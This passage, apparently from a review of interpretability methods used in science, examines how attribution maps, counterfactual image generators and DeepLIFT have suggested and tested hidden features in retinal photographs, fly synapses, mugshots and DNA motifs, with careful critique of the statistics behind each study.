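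They also used feature visualisation, which repeatedly alters an image to raise the network's score for one class. Raising the score for "male" produced thick tubes resembling blood vessels and a sharper, more prominent disc. Raising the score for "female" made the disc fade and produced no tubes. These images suggested what might differ between the sexes and in which direction, while the attribution maps had only shown where to look. Most of the hypotheses' content therefore seems to have come from feature visualisation.

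From these images, Delavari and colleagues hypothesized that the vessels and the optic disc are both more prominent in men. They turned these two general hypotheses into 14 measurable predictions.

### From fourteen predictions to five

The third phase used 100 new photographs and the fourth used 400 more, all from Vancouver. Software traced the vessels, and an ophthalmologist supervised the outlining of the disc. The table gives the effect size, which is the difference between the averages for men and women, measured in standard deviations. A minus sign means the difference went against the prediction. The last column gives the *p*-value after a correction for testing several predictions. Delavari and colleagues used 0.05 as the cutoff for significance.

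| Prediction | Effect size, 100 photographs | Effect size, 400 photographs | Corrected *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| More vessel junctions in men | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.014 |
| More vessel branches in men | 1.07 | 0.27 | 0.016 |
| Darker ring around the disc in men | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.023 |
| Greater total vessel length in men | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.045 |
| More vessel area in men, upper quarter near the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.048 |
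| Larger disc in men | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.177 |
| More vessel area in men, lower quarter near the temple | 0.51 | −0.05 | 0.404 |
| More vessel area in men, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.416 |
| Larger vessel-free zone around the fovea in women | 0.55 | −0.02 | 0.416 |
| More vessel area in men, macula | 0.39 | – | – |
| More vessel area in men, upper quarter near the nose | 0.28 | – | – |
| More vessel area in men, lower quarter near the nose | 0.23 | – | – |
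| Sharper disc edge in men | 0.22 | – | – |
| Brighter disc in men | −0.07 | – | – |

Delavari and colleagues report that nine predictions passed the third phase, but their figures show ten with *p* below 0.05. Their text includes the macula among the nine and omits the whole photograph, but in the fourth phase they tested the whole photograph instead of the macula. The slip does not affect the five predictions that passed both phases.

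If all 14 predictions had been false, tests at the 5% level would have passed 14 × 0.05 = 0.7 of them on average, far fewer than the nine or ten that passed. But the tests are not fully separate pieces of evidence, because ten of the predictions are about blood vessels and some, such as those about the numbers of junctions and branches, use almost the same measurement. If the men among the 75 patients in this phase happened to have unusually rich vessels, many of the tests would have passed together.

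The fourth phase is a much better safeguard, since the same chance result is unlikely to occur twice. Most of the effects shrank by two thirds or more, which is common when researchers pick the largest differences from a small sample. Five effects remained statistically significant after the correction.

According to the preprint, the 400 photographs came from 297 patients, so about a hundred patients supplied both eyes. The two sets contain 75 and 297 patients, or 372 in all, but the preprint gives a total of 367, so five patients were apparently in both. This overlap hardly matters, but the paired eyes matter more because a person's two eyes tend to be alike, and the second adds less information than a new person would. Delavari and colleagues used an ordinary *t*-test, which treats every photograph as independent.

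If the correlation between a person's two eyes is 0.7 and no patient supplied more than two photographs, the margins of error grow by about 17%, and only the numbers of junctions and branches remain significant. The *p*-values also match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. One-sided tests are defensible here because the predictions specified directions. Under two-sided tests, only junctions, branches and the ring around the disc would be significant, even without adjusting for paired eyes. With both adjustments, none of the measures would be significant. A new analysis that accounts for paired eyes would settle this better than these estimates.

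The result for the ring around the disc also weakened when Delavari and colleagues, in the preprint, left out eyes with mild abnormalities in that area, such as a tilted disc or a crescent of pigment. The effect size fell from 0.24 to 0.20 and *p* rose to 0.053. They attribute the higher *p*-value to the smaller number of photographs, which is plausible.

The best-supported difference is therefore that the software found about 5% more vessel junctions in men. Men may not actually have more vessels, because software can trace more small branches in a clearer photograph, and the difference could arise if men's photographs were slightly clearer. Evidence from other instruments is mixed. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* found no sex difference in vessel density in the macula, but describes earlier studies that found a higher density in men or in older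 women. Like previous studies, it found that women have a thinner macula, even after allowing for the length of the eye. Thickness is hard to see in an ordinary photograph, but it might be part of what the networks use in the macula.

### Teaching people to tell the difference

Delavari and colleagues then tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Each trial showed a man's retina beside a woman's, and the observer had to choose the man's. Observers judged 100 pairs, had about 15 minutes of training, and judged 100 pairs again. They received no feedback in either test.

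| | Before training | During practice | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Novices | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

The ophthalmologists' scores before training had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, so the 95% interval for their average is

51.6 ± 2.06 × 6.5/√26, or about 49% to 54%

The 90% interval is 49.4% to 53.8%, inside the 45% to 55% range from the earlier example of an equivalence test. The novices' result would also pass that test. On average, then, the untrained observers performed close to chance.

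A few novices may have done more than guess. Guessing on 100 pairs would give individual scores a standard deviation of about 5 points, but the novices' standard deviation was 8. Some may have responded to a real difference between the sexes, a few of them by consistently choosing the wrong eye. Or they may have relied on an irrelevant cue that happened to favour one sex in these pairs.

The rise to 66% is clear in both groups, and the ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with research on sexing day-old chicks, a job thought to take years to learn. In that research, novices matched professionals after being told which feature to look for. The observers likewise learned to use something in the retinas that people could see but had not noticed.

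It is less certain that they learned the five features. The effect size in the earlier table is the same quantity as *d*′, so it can be converted into a score on pairs. Someone who measured the number of junctions perfectly, with an effect size of 0.30, would sort only about 58% of pairs correctly. If all five features were independent, using them together would give

*d*′ = √(0.30² + 0.27² + 0.24² + 0.21² + 0.19²) ≈ 0.55

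or about 65% of pairs. But junctions, branches and total length overlap a great deal. Counting only junctions, the ring and the upper quarter gives about 62%. The observers scored 66% by eye.

The test photographs may have shown larger differences than the 400 did. People may also judge vessel prominence better than the software measures it. Or they may have learned some other cue during practice, in which case their improvement is not evidence for the five features.

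During training, observers first saw a presentation about the features and then practised on 50 pairs, learning the right answer after each one. No group practised without seeing the presentation, so the experiment cannot show how much the presentation contributed.

Two pieces of indirect evidence suggest that it did contribute. A novice who began practice by guessing and improved steadily to a perfect score would average 75% over the 50 pairs. The novices averaged 80%, so they were probably well above chance almost from the start, unless the practice pairs were unusually easy. (They may have been, since scores fell again in the final test.)

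The other evidence comes from an online quiz by Dieck and colleagues. Its 210 participants read a tutorial on the angles between blood vessels, practised on 50 photographs with feedback, and then classified 50 more. They averaged 54% correct, compared with 82.9% for the network. They also did worse than Delavari and colleagues' observers, who compared two photographs at a time. Classifying one photograph at a time is harder, but the difference remains after allowing for this, with a *d*′ of about 0.20 compared with 0.58. Fifty examples with feedback are therefore not always enough to teach the task. However, the two studies used different photographs and participants, so comparing them is no substitute for a control group.

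### Does the network use these features?

The sex differences that Delavari and colleagues found may not be the ones the network uses. They argue in their preprint that they are, because the hypotheses came only from studying the network. But a person who looks at a map of the vessels and guesses that men have more branches may be right even if the network ignores branches.

The feature visualisations provide some evidence, because the images with added tubes raised the network's score for "male". But the procedure changes the whole image, so the tubes may not have caused the rise. The tubes were thick, like the main arteries and veins, but the measurements did not confirm that men have thicker vessels. In the 400 photographs, men's vessels were about 2% longer in total but covered the same share of the image. If the network responds to thick vessels, it is using something other than the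 difference in length that the researchers verified.

The researchers could easily test whether the network uses these features by lightening the ring around the disc, or erasing some small branches, and running the network again. They could also check whether, among men alone, eyes with more branches get higher "male" scores. Delavari and colleagues instead note that trained observers did about as well as the network, which they say is consistent with people having learned every cue the network used. But people and a network can perform equally well using different cues, and a more complex network in the preprint reached an AUC of 0.785 on the hospital's photographs.

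It is also unclear whether the maps were necessary. Yamashita and colleagues worked from anatomical knowledge, although the success of Poplin and colleagues' networks had prompted them to look. They measured about 40 properties of the retina and found sex differences in the vessels, the optic disc and the colour of the area around it. The colour difference is similar to the darker ring, one of Delavari and colleagues' five features. Combining the best measurements identified sex correctly 77.9% of the time, but 76 of the 112 people were men, so answering "man" every time would have been right 68% of the time. Delavari and colleagues also criticise the study for not correcting for its many comparisons.

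Delavari and colleagues' result shows that a list of differences drawn up after looking at a network can contain some true predictions. There is no second list to compare it with, so the result doesn't show whether the maps helped. To find out, researchers could ask one group of ophthalmologists to propose 14 differences from a network's maps and another to propose 14 from anatomy alone, then test both lists on the same photographs. A third group could work from the maps of a network trained on shuffled labels.

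### Work since 2023

The five small differences explain only a little of what the best networks can do. Even if they were independent, together they would provide only about a fifth of the *d*′ of a network with an AUC of 0.97. *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), an article from the Vancouver research institute VCHRI, nevertheless presented the study as an explanation. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still describes the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive, despite heat maps and measurements.

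*Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* (2024) combined 42 measured properties of the retina into an index of how male or female an eye appears, then examined how the index relates to body height and the length of the eye. Men are taller on average and tend to have longer eyes, so some apparent sex differences in the retina may be differences in size. These differences would still be real, but researchers would learn little from them about how sex itself affects the retina.

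The Vancouver group used its maps to look for sex differences in an eye disease caused by diabetes (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*). They chose 2,967 photographs so that the men and women were similar in age, ethnicity and severity of disease, which removes several possible confounders. According to the Centre for Brain Health's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes related blindness risk prevention*, the Guided Grad-CAM maps led the researchers to hypothesize that women are at greater risk of swelling in the macula and men are at greater risk of the most advanced form of the disease. They describe this as unconfirmed and have begun a follow-up study. The hypothesis has reached only the second of their four phases.

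Other researchers generate altered retinal images instead of marking regions. *Exploring Healthy Retinal Aging with Deep Learning* (2023) did this with OCT scans to show the effects of age and sex. For photographs, Ilanchezian's thesis describes a diffusion model, which builds realistic images by gradually removing noise, guided by a classifier. Specialists could not tell its images from real ones, but the classifiers it was used to explain detected disease, not sex. The review *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)* describes how Lang and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator to show the visual properties that a classifier associates with demographic traits and diseases. They used retinal photographs among other images and treated the results as hypotheses. According to the review, the method was not designed to identify causes, so each property would still have to be measured in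 new patients.

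## Does comparison with a counterfactual image find hidden features better?

In the retina studies, people had to guess what was different about the regions the attribution maps marked. The fly synapse study reduced this guesswork by pairing each image with a counterfactual, a copy altered to belong to another class, so people could look for what had changed.

Eckstein and colleagues first tried ordinary attribution methods, but the marked areas were too large and varied too much between images to interpret. They suspected that the methods were marking distractors, such as the direction a synapse faces or the thickness of the tissue slice. Distractors can affect a network's calculation without distinguishing one class from another.

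### Turning one synapse into another

Eckstein and colleagues described their four-step alternative in the 2021 paper *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, where they worked with two-dimensional images of 128 by 128 pixels.

The first is to generate the counterfactual with a cycle-GAN, a pair of networks that translate images between two classes. One network turns GABA synapses into acetylcholine synapses, for example, and the other does the reverse. Two further networks, the discriminators, learn to tell real images from translated ones, and the translators learn to fool them. This alone would allow a translator to replace a GABA synapse with any realistic acetylcholine synapse. Training therefore also requires that translating an image there and back should nearly recover the original:

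‖*G*₂(*G*₁(*x*)) − *x*‖ should be small

Here *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the two translators. Eckstein and colleagues trained a separate cycle-GAN for each pair of transmitters, 15 in all, without using the classifier. To discourage needless changes, they chose a design that can easily learn to return an image as it was.

Next, Eckstein and colleagues ran the classifier on each translated image and kept the pair only if the image scored at least 0.8 for the intended class.

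They then ran DeepLIFT with the counterfactual as the reference. A pixel that the translation left unchanged therefore scores zero, however bright it is.

Finally, they turned the map into a mask *m* by keeping only the pixels above some threshold, smoothed its edges, and copied the real pixels inside it into the counterfactual:

*x*_hybrid = *m* · *x*_real + (1 − *m*) · *x*_counterfactual

If the classifier's prediction returns to the original class, the copied region was enough to change it. Eckstein and colleagues tried many thresholds to find the smallest mask with the largest effect.

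### What the new reference leaves out

Suppose a network's raw score for acetylcholine is 4 times the brightness of the cell membrane plus 5 times the brightness of the gap between the cells. In a real acetylcholine synapse, the membrane's brightness is 0.9 and the gap's is 0.6, so the score is 6.6. In the GABA counterfactual, the membrane's brightness is the same but the gap's is 0.4, so the score is 5.6.

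With a black reference, DeepLIFT gives the membrane a score of 3.6 and the gap 3.0, so the membrane looks more important. With the counterfactual image as the reference, the membrane scores 0 and the gap scores 1. Both maps are correct, but only the second shows what separates the two classes.

A counterfactual reference can also prevent suppressors from receiving credit. In the earlier example, *x*₁ is a signal plus noise, *x*₂ is the noise alone, and the model computes *x*₁ − *x*₂. Take an input of (4, 3), where the signal is 1 and the noise is 3. An ideal translator would change the signal to −1 and keep the noise, giving (2, 3). With that reference, DeepLIFT would give *x*₁ a score of 2 and the suppressor, *x*₂, a score of 0.

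Many other methods search for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, which would change the suppressor as much as the informative feature. The translator does better because it has to produce images that resemble the other class as a whole. If it always raised the noise by 1, the noise in the translated images would be too high on average, and a discriminator could learn to detect this. But training does not rule out every change to the noise. If the noise is negative as often as it is positive, a translator that always reversed the noise's sign would still produce realistic images, and translating them back would recover the originals.

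### Scoring a map by copying pixels back

Eckstein and colleagues also used the hybrid images to compare attribution methods. They copied back more and more pixels, starting with those the map ranked highest, and plotted the rise in the score for the original class against the share of the image copied. They scored each map by the area under this curve. Suppose the counterfactual has a GABA score of 0.05. If copying 10% of the pixels raises this steadily to 0.95, and copying more makes no difference, the area is about 0.86. If the score instead rises evenly, reaching 0.95 only when the whole image has been copied, the area is 0.45.

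The table shows the results for the synapses.

| Method | Map from the real image alone | Map from the real image and its counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Gradient times input | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.28 | 0.62 |

A random map scored 0.41, so ordinary DeepLIFT was barely better than chance on this test. Subtracting one image from the other, without an attribution method, scored 0.63. This was higher than any map made from the real image alone, so much of the improvement comes from having a good pair of images. Applying DeepLIFT to the pair added another 0.16, presumably by ignoring changes that did not matter to the classifier. On handwritten digits, however, subtraction and DeepLIFT with a counterfactual both scored 0.84.

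Some studies use the plain difference between the original image and its counterfactual as the explanation. *Counterfactual Explanation of Brain Activity Classifiers Using Image-To-Image Transfer* (2022) did this with maps of brain activity, for example by turning a map recorded during a movement task into one that a classifier would assign to an emotion task. The synapse scores suggest that a plain difference can include a good deal that the classifier does not use.

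Counterfactuals helped most when a class depended on something missing. Eckstein and colleagues made artificial images that each contained two of three shapes, and the classifier had to name the absent one. Ordinary DeepLIFT scored 0.51, close to a random map's 0.48, but with a counterfactual reference it scored 0.91. A counterfactual adds the missing object to the image, so the method can mark it. Maps in the planted-watermark experiments also did poorly when a class depended on something absent.

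These scores are good evidence that the marked region affects this classifier, because copying pixels directly tests the effect of changing the classifier's input. They are weaker evidence that ordinary DeepLIFT is unfaithful. In the membrane example, a map with a black reference would score badly because the membrane is the same in both images, even though the network uses it. The test also measures only how well a map picks out a region, and nobody compared how many features people could correctly identify with each kind of map.

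Copying a region also changes all of its properties at once. If the gap in the hybrid is darker, narrower and smoother than in the counterfactual, the experiment cannot show which of the three differences affected the classifier's output. To test brightness alone, a researcher could brighten the gap in a real image with ordinary editing software and run the classifier again.

### What the generator can add or miss

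A translator may make changes unrelated to the difference between the classes. The mask should leave these out if the classifier ignores them, but it will include any that the classifier responds to, and those will look like newly discovered differences between the classes.

Such changes can be too faint to see. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that a cycle-GAN trained to turn aerial photographs into street maps encoded details of the photographs in the maps as an almost invisible pattern, which helped it reconstruct the photographs from the maps. A similar pattern in a translated synapse image might influence a classifier, just as adversarial changes do. The best protection is to measure the suspected feature in real images, which contain no traces of the generator.

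A generator can also miss features. Suppose a classifier recognises 70% of glutamate synapses by one feature and the rest by another that the generator has not learned to change. Translations of the second group would fail the 0.8 threshold and be discarded, and a reader looking at the remaining pairs might conclude that the classifier used only the first feature. Eckstein and colleagues warn that discarding failed pairs may bias the results. They also mention mode collapse, in which a generator learns to produce only some of the variety in its training images and so may never show features that occur in the rest.

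The method has been revised twice. Eckstein's *Discriminative Attribution from Paired Images* reports tests on six datasets. Funke Lab's *QuAC* (2024) describes the successor, Quantitative Attribution with Counterfactuals, which replaces the cycle-GANs with a StarGAN, a single generator that can translate between all the classes.

QuAC also copies in the opposite direction, putting the marked region from the generated image into the real one, so most of the final picture is real. In an example from Funke Lab's tutorial *So you’ve decided to use QuAC…*, the generator had needlessly altered a cell membrane, and the mask removed this change. QuAC then ranks the pairs so that people can start with those in which a small region had a large effect.

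The direction of copying matters when either of two features is enough for a class. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that counterfactual tests on neural networks tend to miss causes of this kind. Suppose a synapse has two signs of GABA, either of which is enough for the classifier to label it GABA, and the counterfactual has neither. Under the 2021 method, copying one sign into the counterfactual restores the GABA classification, so the smallest mask leaves out the other. QuAC's mask has to cover both, because removing only one sign from the real image doesn't change the classification. For the same reason, a test that removed one feature at a time would find neither.

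### Checking the features on real synapses

For the version published in 2024, Eckstein and colleagues compared pairs of real and counterfactual images and recorded what had changed. They accepted a feature only if it appeared in both directions of translation. For example, translating GABA into acetylcholine brightened the gap, and the reverse translation darkened it. They found at least one feature for each of the 15 pairs of transmitters.

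Annotators who did not know the predicted transmitter then checked the features on 222 unaltered images. They confirmed the differences in the gap and the vesicles, and also that glutamate synapses have a darker T-bar (a T-shaped structure where a fly neuron releases its transmitter) than acetylcholine synapses. These checks covered only acetylcholine, GABA and glutamate, so the features for the other 12 transmitter pairs still depend on people's reading of the generated images.

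The result for vesicle size is less certain than its *p*-value suggests. The statistical test treated about 2,500 vesicles as independent, although they came from only about 137 synapses, or 18.5 vesicles each. Vesicles in one synapse may resemble each other, as a person's two eyes do. If the correlation between them were only 0.1, the margin of error would grow by a factor of

√(1 + 17.5 × 0.1) ≈ 1.66

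and a *p*-value of 0.001 would rise to about 0.05. The reported value was 0.001 or lower, so the difference may well survive a better analysis, but the number of vesicles makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Eckstein and colleagues also tested how much the confirmed features explain. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the three transmitters using three measured features from 219 synapses. It was 52% accurate, against 33% for guessing. The test set contained only about 44 synapses, so the 95% interval is roughly 37% to 67%. Even the upper end is far below the 87% that the original network achieved on six transmitters. The features are informative, but the network must also be using other features, or using these in a way that the three measurements miss. Eckstein and colleagues conclude that their list of features is incomplete.

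### Does the difference come from the transmitter?

There is good evidence that the information the network uses is not specific to one fly or one microscope. Eckstein and colleagues trained a second network on another fly's brain, imaged with a different technique, and it classified 78% of single synapses and 91% of neurons correctly. Of the 2,626 cell types they could match between the brains, 95% received the same classification in both. The first network also correctly classified 96% of about 29,000 acetylcholine neurons in the part of the brain that processes vision, which had supplied few of its training examples. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* has since applied the approach to that region, where laboratory methods had already established the transmitters of dozens of cell types.

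The evidence is much weaker for the rarer transmitters, because their training examples came from very few neurons. The last column of the table covers cell types with a known transmitter, some of which also supplied training data.

| Transmitter | Neurons | Synapses | Known cell types classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acetylcholine | 587 | 153,593 | 91% |
| GABA | 175 | 32,836 | 96% |
| Dopamine | 83 | 9,526 | 90% |
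| Glutamate | 50 | 7,953 | 91% |
| Octopamine | 6 | 2,924 | 85% |
| Serotonin | 5 | 4,732 | 33% |

The 4,732 serotonin synapses came from only five neurons, so anything those neurons have in common could look like a sign of serotonin. This may have happened when the network classified about 20 large neurons as serotonin neurons, although they are known for releasing neuropeptides, another kind of signalling molecule. Eckstein and colleagues suggest that this is because some of the serotonin neurons used for training also release neuropeptides. A cycle-GAN trained on the same examples would learn the same confounder and add it to its counterfactuals. The test on separate lineages could not expose the problem, because its test set contained no serotonin or octopamine neurons.

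The network's largest error was on Kenyon cells, which help flies learn about smells. These cells release acetylcholine, but the network predicted dopamine for 99.9% of them. The training data did not include Kenyon cells, partly because their synapses look unusual.

Eckstein and colleagues found evidence against one possible explanation, that the image around a Kenyon cell synapse often includes parts of nearby dopamine synapses. If this caused the error, it should be most common where dopamine neurons are dense. But dopamine was the most common prediction for 95% of the cells' dendrites, which lie in a region with few dopamine connections, and for 77% of their axons, which lie in a region with many. They could not rule out a related problem in training, when Kenyon cell synapses near the labelled dopamine synapses might have taught the network to associate the two.

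Funke Lab's *What's in a QuAC?* describes a later attempt to explain the error with counterfactuals. The researchers translated Kenyon cell synapses from "dopamine" to acetylcholine and noted the changes in 100 of the highest-scoring pairs. They saw changes in the vesicles, the receiving side of the synapse and the length of the gap, among other features. Three of the common changes also separate dopamine from acetylcholine in cells that the network classifies correctly. The lab concluded that Kenyon cell synapses really do look more like the dopamine synapses in the training data.

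This conclusion is plausible, but the counterfactuals are weak evidence for it. The generator had learned to turn dopamine synapses into acetylcholine synapses, so it would tend to make its usual changes to any image, and the ranking favoured changes that shifted the classifier's prediction. The lab proposes a better test that uses neither the generator nor the classifier. In flies, synapses with longer gaps tend to have more receiving neurons, and the fly brain's wiring diagram records the number at each synapse. Researchers could compare these numbers for Kenyon cells, dopamine neurons and other acetylcholine neurons. If Kenyon cells have similar numbers to dopamine neurons, a long gap cannot be a sign of dopamine itself, although it would still help to predict dopamine in most of the brain.

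### Showing the change

Eckstein and colleagues used the counterfactual mainly to find a region. Other researchers show people the whole change, sometimes in an exaggerated form.

In *Scientific Discovery by Generating Counterfactuals using Image Translation*, Narayanaswamy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020) studied networks that detect diabetic swelling of the macula from ordinary retinal photographs. The swelling is a change in thickness, which a flat photograph does not show directly. They also used a cycle-GAN but, according to Eckstein and colleagues, applied it to the same image several times, so that each pass increased the visible difference. This could make a faint feature easy to see, but it would also exaggerate the generator's artefacts.

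The generated photographs drew attention to hard exudates, among other changes. Doctors already associated these yellowish deposits with the swelling. To test their suspected features, the researchers trained a model on those features alone and compared its performance with the original network's. The three-feature synapse classifier was the same kind of test. If the restricted model does much worse, as it did for the synapses, people have not found everything the network uses. If it does equally well, the features contain enough information to explain the network's performance, but the network may still rely on others that are equally informative.

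Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, used a classifier to guide the training of an image generator. They searched the generator for separate visual properties that affected the classifier's output, and produced images in which only one property increased or decreased. These images are easier to interpret than a cycle-GAN's translation, which can change several properties at once.

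A panel of experts from several fields then suggested what each property was and why it might predict the label. The study covered eight tasks with photographs of the retina or the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays. Some properties were known signs of disease, such as an enlarged heart. Others were confounders, such as eye make-up, which made a classifier more likely to predict low levels of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. This is probably because women tend to have less haemoglobin than men and wear more make-up.

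An attribution map could have marked the eyelids in those photographs, but someone would still have had to work out that the classifier was responding to make-up rather than skin colour. The generated change made that clear, but it could not show why make-up predicted low haemoglobin. The panel had to work that out from its knowledge of people.

Later methods mostly try to produce more realistic images. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses a diffusion model, and can also generate images that show how two classifiers differ. This would be useful when two equally accurate networks may rely on different features.

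Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, note that methods which change pixels by following the gradient tend to produce adversarial examples, whose changes people cannot see. Their method instead changes a generator's compact description of the image, which keeps the result close to realistic images. It can also score how much named properties changed between the original and the counterfactual. These scores are easy to read, but they cover only properties that someone has already named, so a person still has to look at the images to find an unknown feature.

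### Mugshots and judges

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) used generated images to study how judges decide whether to jail a defendant before trial. They trained a network to predict the decision from the defendant's mugshot. The mugshot alone accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in the decisions.

Ludwig and Mullainathan wanted to find out which facial features affected a network's prediction of whether a defendant would be jailed. They trained a generator on faces and used it to make pairs of versions of a face, one with a higher predicted chance of jail than the other. People looked at many pairs, guessed which face the network rated as more likely to be jailed, and described the difference in their own words. A common answer was that one face looked better groomed.

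Ludwig and Mullainathan tested this hypothesis on real mugshots. Other people rated how well groomed each defendant looked, and the ratings predicted the judges' decisions even after the researchers controlled for race, age and facial traits that psychologists had already studied. The researchers then generated new pairs that differed in ways other than grooming, and people noticed that some faces were heavier (wider or fuller). Defendants who looked well groomed or had heavier faces were more likely to go free.

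Repeating the search after accounting for the first feature is a useful addition to the method. In the fly study, the low accuracy of the three-feature classifier showed that something was missing, but not what. Researchers could generate new pairs of synapses with the same gap, vesicles and T-bar, and look at what still changes.

The tests on real mugshots did not depend on the generator, so an artefact in the generated faces could not have produced the association with judges' decisions. But the association does not show that grooming influences judges. A defendant who is homeless or addicted to drugs may look less well groomed, and the judge may be responding to those circumstances or to something else in the courtroom.

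Ludwig and Mullainathan also had an advantage over the fly researchers. Their label was a decision made by judges, so any facial feature that influenced it had to be visible to people, even if the judges did not know that it affected them. A synapse's transmitter does not depend on what people see, so the features that reveal it may be too faint for people to notice or name, even in a good counterfactual.

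## How have DeepLIFT findings in DNA been tested in the laboratory?

Features in DNA are easier to describe and test than features in photographs. A DNA feature is a string of letters, so anyone can write it down exactly. Researchers can also change the letters in a living cell and measure what happens, which they cannot do with the blood vessels in a person's retina.

In DNA, a hidden feature is one that earlier statistical analyses missed. Every letter is visible, but nobody can tell what a stretch of DNA does by reading it.

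Most of this research concerns how cells switch genes on. Proteins called transcription factors control genes by attaching to motifs, such as the GATA1 and TAL1 motifs in the simulated DNA test of DeepLIFT. A motif is typically 6 to 12 letters long. An enhancer is a stretch of a few hundred letters with several motifs that raises the activity of a gene, sometimes from far away. *Decoding the cis-regulatory information of enhancer sequences* (de Almeida, 2023) describes an enhancer a million letters from its gene, where changing one letter can cause a person to be born with extra fingers. Biologists know many motifs, but they know much less about how the motifs' spacing and surroundings affect what an enhancer does.

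### How BPNet suggested spacing rules

Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021), in *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, studied four transcription factors (Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4) in mouse embryonic stem cells. The team, which included two of DeepLIFT's creators, Shrikumar and Kundaje, first measured where each protein binds to DNA. They used an enzyme that digests a strand from one end until the protein blocks it, then sequenced the DNA to find the exact letter where the enzyme stopped. They found 147,974 regions, each 1,000 letters long, where at least one of the proteins bound.

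The researchers then trained a convolutional network, BPNet, to predict from a region's DNA sequence how often the enzyme would stop at each position. The measurements partly reflect quirks of the experiment, so during training the network also received a control measurement that could account for them. On chromosomes kept out of training, BPNet predicted the positions of strong binding about as well as a repeat of the experiment did. It was worse at predicting total binding in a region, where its correlation with the measurements was 0.62, compared with 0.94 between repeats.

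Next, the team used DeepLIFT to score each letter. BPNet has a separate output for every position on each of the two strands of DNA, or 2,000 outputs per protein, so a letter has 2,000 contributions. The team combined them into one score:

*C* = Σₖ *C*ₖ × *p*ₖ

Here *C*ₖ is the letter's contribution to output *k*, and *p*ₖ is the share of that strand's binding that the network predicts at that position. Contributions to positions with more predicted binding therefore get more weight.

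Each of these maps covers only one region, and a program called TF-MoDISco compares them. It picks out short stretches whose scores are higher than expected in shuffled DNA, extends them to 70 letters, aligns them and groups similar ones. For each group, it averages the scores at each position. The result looks like an ordinary motif, but the size of each letter shows how much it contributed to the prediction rather than how often it occurs.

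This difference mattered for 18 of the 51 patterns that TF-MoDISco found. These were more than 40 letters long, and most came from retrotransposons, pieces of DNA that have copied themselves around the genome. The copies share long stretches of letters because they have a common origin, whether or not those letters have a function. A program that searches for frequent patterns would report the whole stretch, while the averaged DeepLIFT scores were high only for the short parts that affected predicted binding. Retrotransposons can also mislead a search for spacing rules. They accounted for 83% of the most frequent distances between pairs of motifs.

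Avsec and colleagues chose 11 representative motifs from the other 33 patterns and simulated how some of them affect one another. They placed one motif in random DNA and recorded the height of the predicted binding, *h*(A). They then added a second motif at a chosen distance and recorded the height at the first motif again, *h*(AB). If the ratio *h*(AB)/*h*(A) is above 1, the second motif helps a protein bind to the first.

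In these simulations, a Sox2 motif or a second Nanog motif helped Nanog bind, but a Nanog motif did not help Sox2 bind. Both effects on Nanog were strongest when the motifs were within about 35 letters of each other, and they peaked about every 10.5 letters. This is the length of one turn of the DNA helix, so motifs separated by a multiple of it lie on the same side of the helix.

In the real mouse genome, too, Nanog motifs tended to lie at multiples of about 10.5 letters from one another, and measured Nanog binding was higher at those distances. This check is not fully independent, because the network's scores helped to locate the motifs, but the binding measurements did not depend on the network. Five networks trained on different parts of the data gave the same spacing pattern.

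Biologists had long suspected that position around the DNA helix could matter, but earlier studies of Nanog had not found this pattern. The pattern is a good example of an unnoticed feature, because anyone who knows the motif and suspects regular spacing can plot the distances and see it.

### Editing two motifs

Avsec and colleagues then tested some of the predictions in living cells. They chose a place on chromosome 10 with a Sox2 motif and a Nanog motif about 120 letters apart. They used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change two letters in one motif or the other, grew three separate cell lines for each edit, and measured the binding of both proteins again.

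| Edited motif | Sox2 binding | Nanog binding |
|---|---|---|
| Sox2 | Lost at the edited motif | Almost completely lost near the edited motif, reduced at the Nanog motif |
| Nanog | No noticeable change | Lost at the edited motif, reduced nearby |

The results agreed with BPNet's predictions. Damaging the Sox2 motif affected Nanog binding, but damaging the Nanog motif did not affect Sox2 binding. This asymmetry is more informative about the network than the loss of each protein's binding at its own damaged motif, which anyone would expect. Confounding in the original data cannot explain the asymmetry, because the team changed the DNA itself and otherwise treated the cells the same way.

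However, Avsec and colleagues edited only two of the 241,005 motifs they had located with the network's help, both at one site. Testing three cell lines per edit showed that the result is repeatable at that site, but not that it holds elsewhere. The researchers had chosen the site partly because Nanog binding there was periodic.

The edits also did not test the 10.5-letter rule, because they damaged motifs without moving them. Inserting five letters between two neighbouring Nanog motifs would test the rule directly by turning one motif to the opposite side of the helix. If the rule is right, Nanog should then bind less strongly, and inserting five or six more letters should restore most of the binding.

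TF-MoDISco found motifs for Zic3 and Esrrb, two proteins that Avsec and colleagues had not measured, and new binding experiments supported both motifs. The team also used published data from cells in which researchers had removed Oct4 or Sox2. Removing either protein makes the DNA less accessible in some places, and BPNet's highest-scoring motifs for these proteins matched those places better than the motifs found by two standard programs, MEME and HOMER.

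### DeepSTARR and tens of thousands of enhancers

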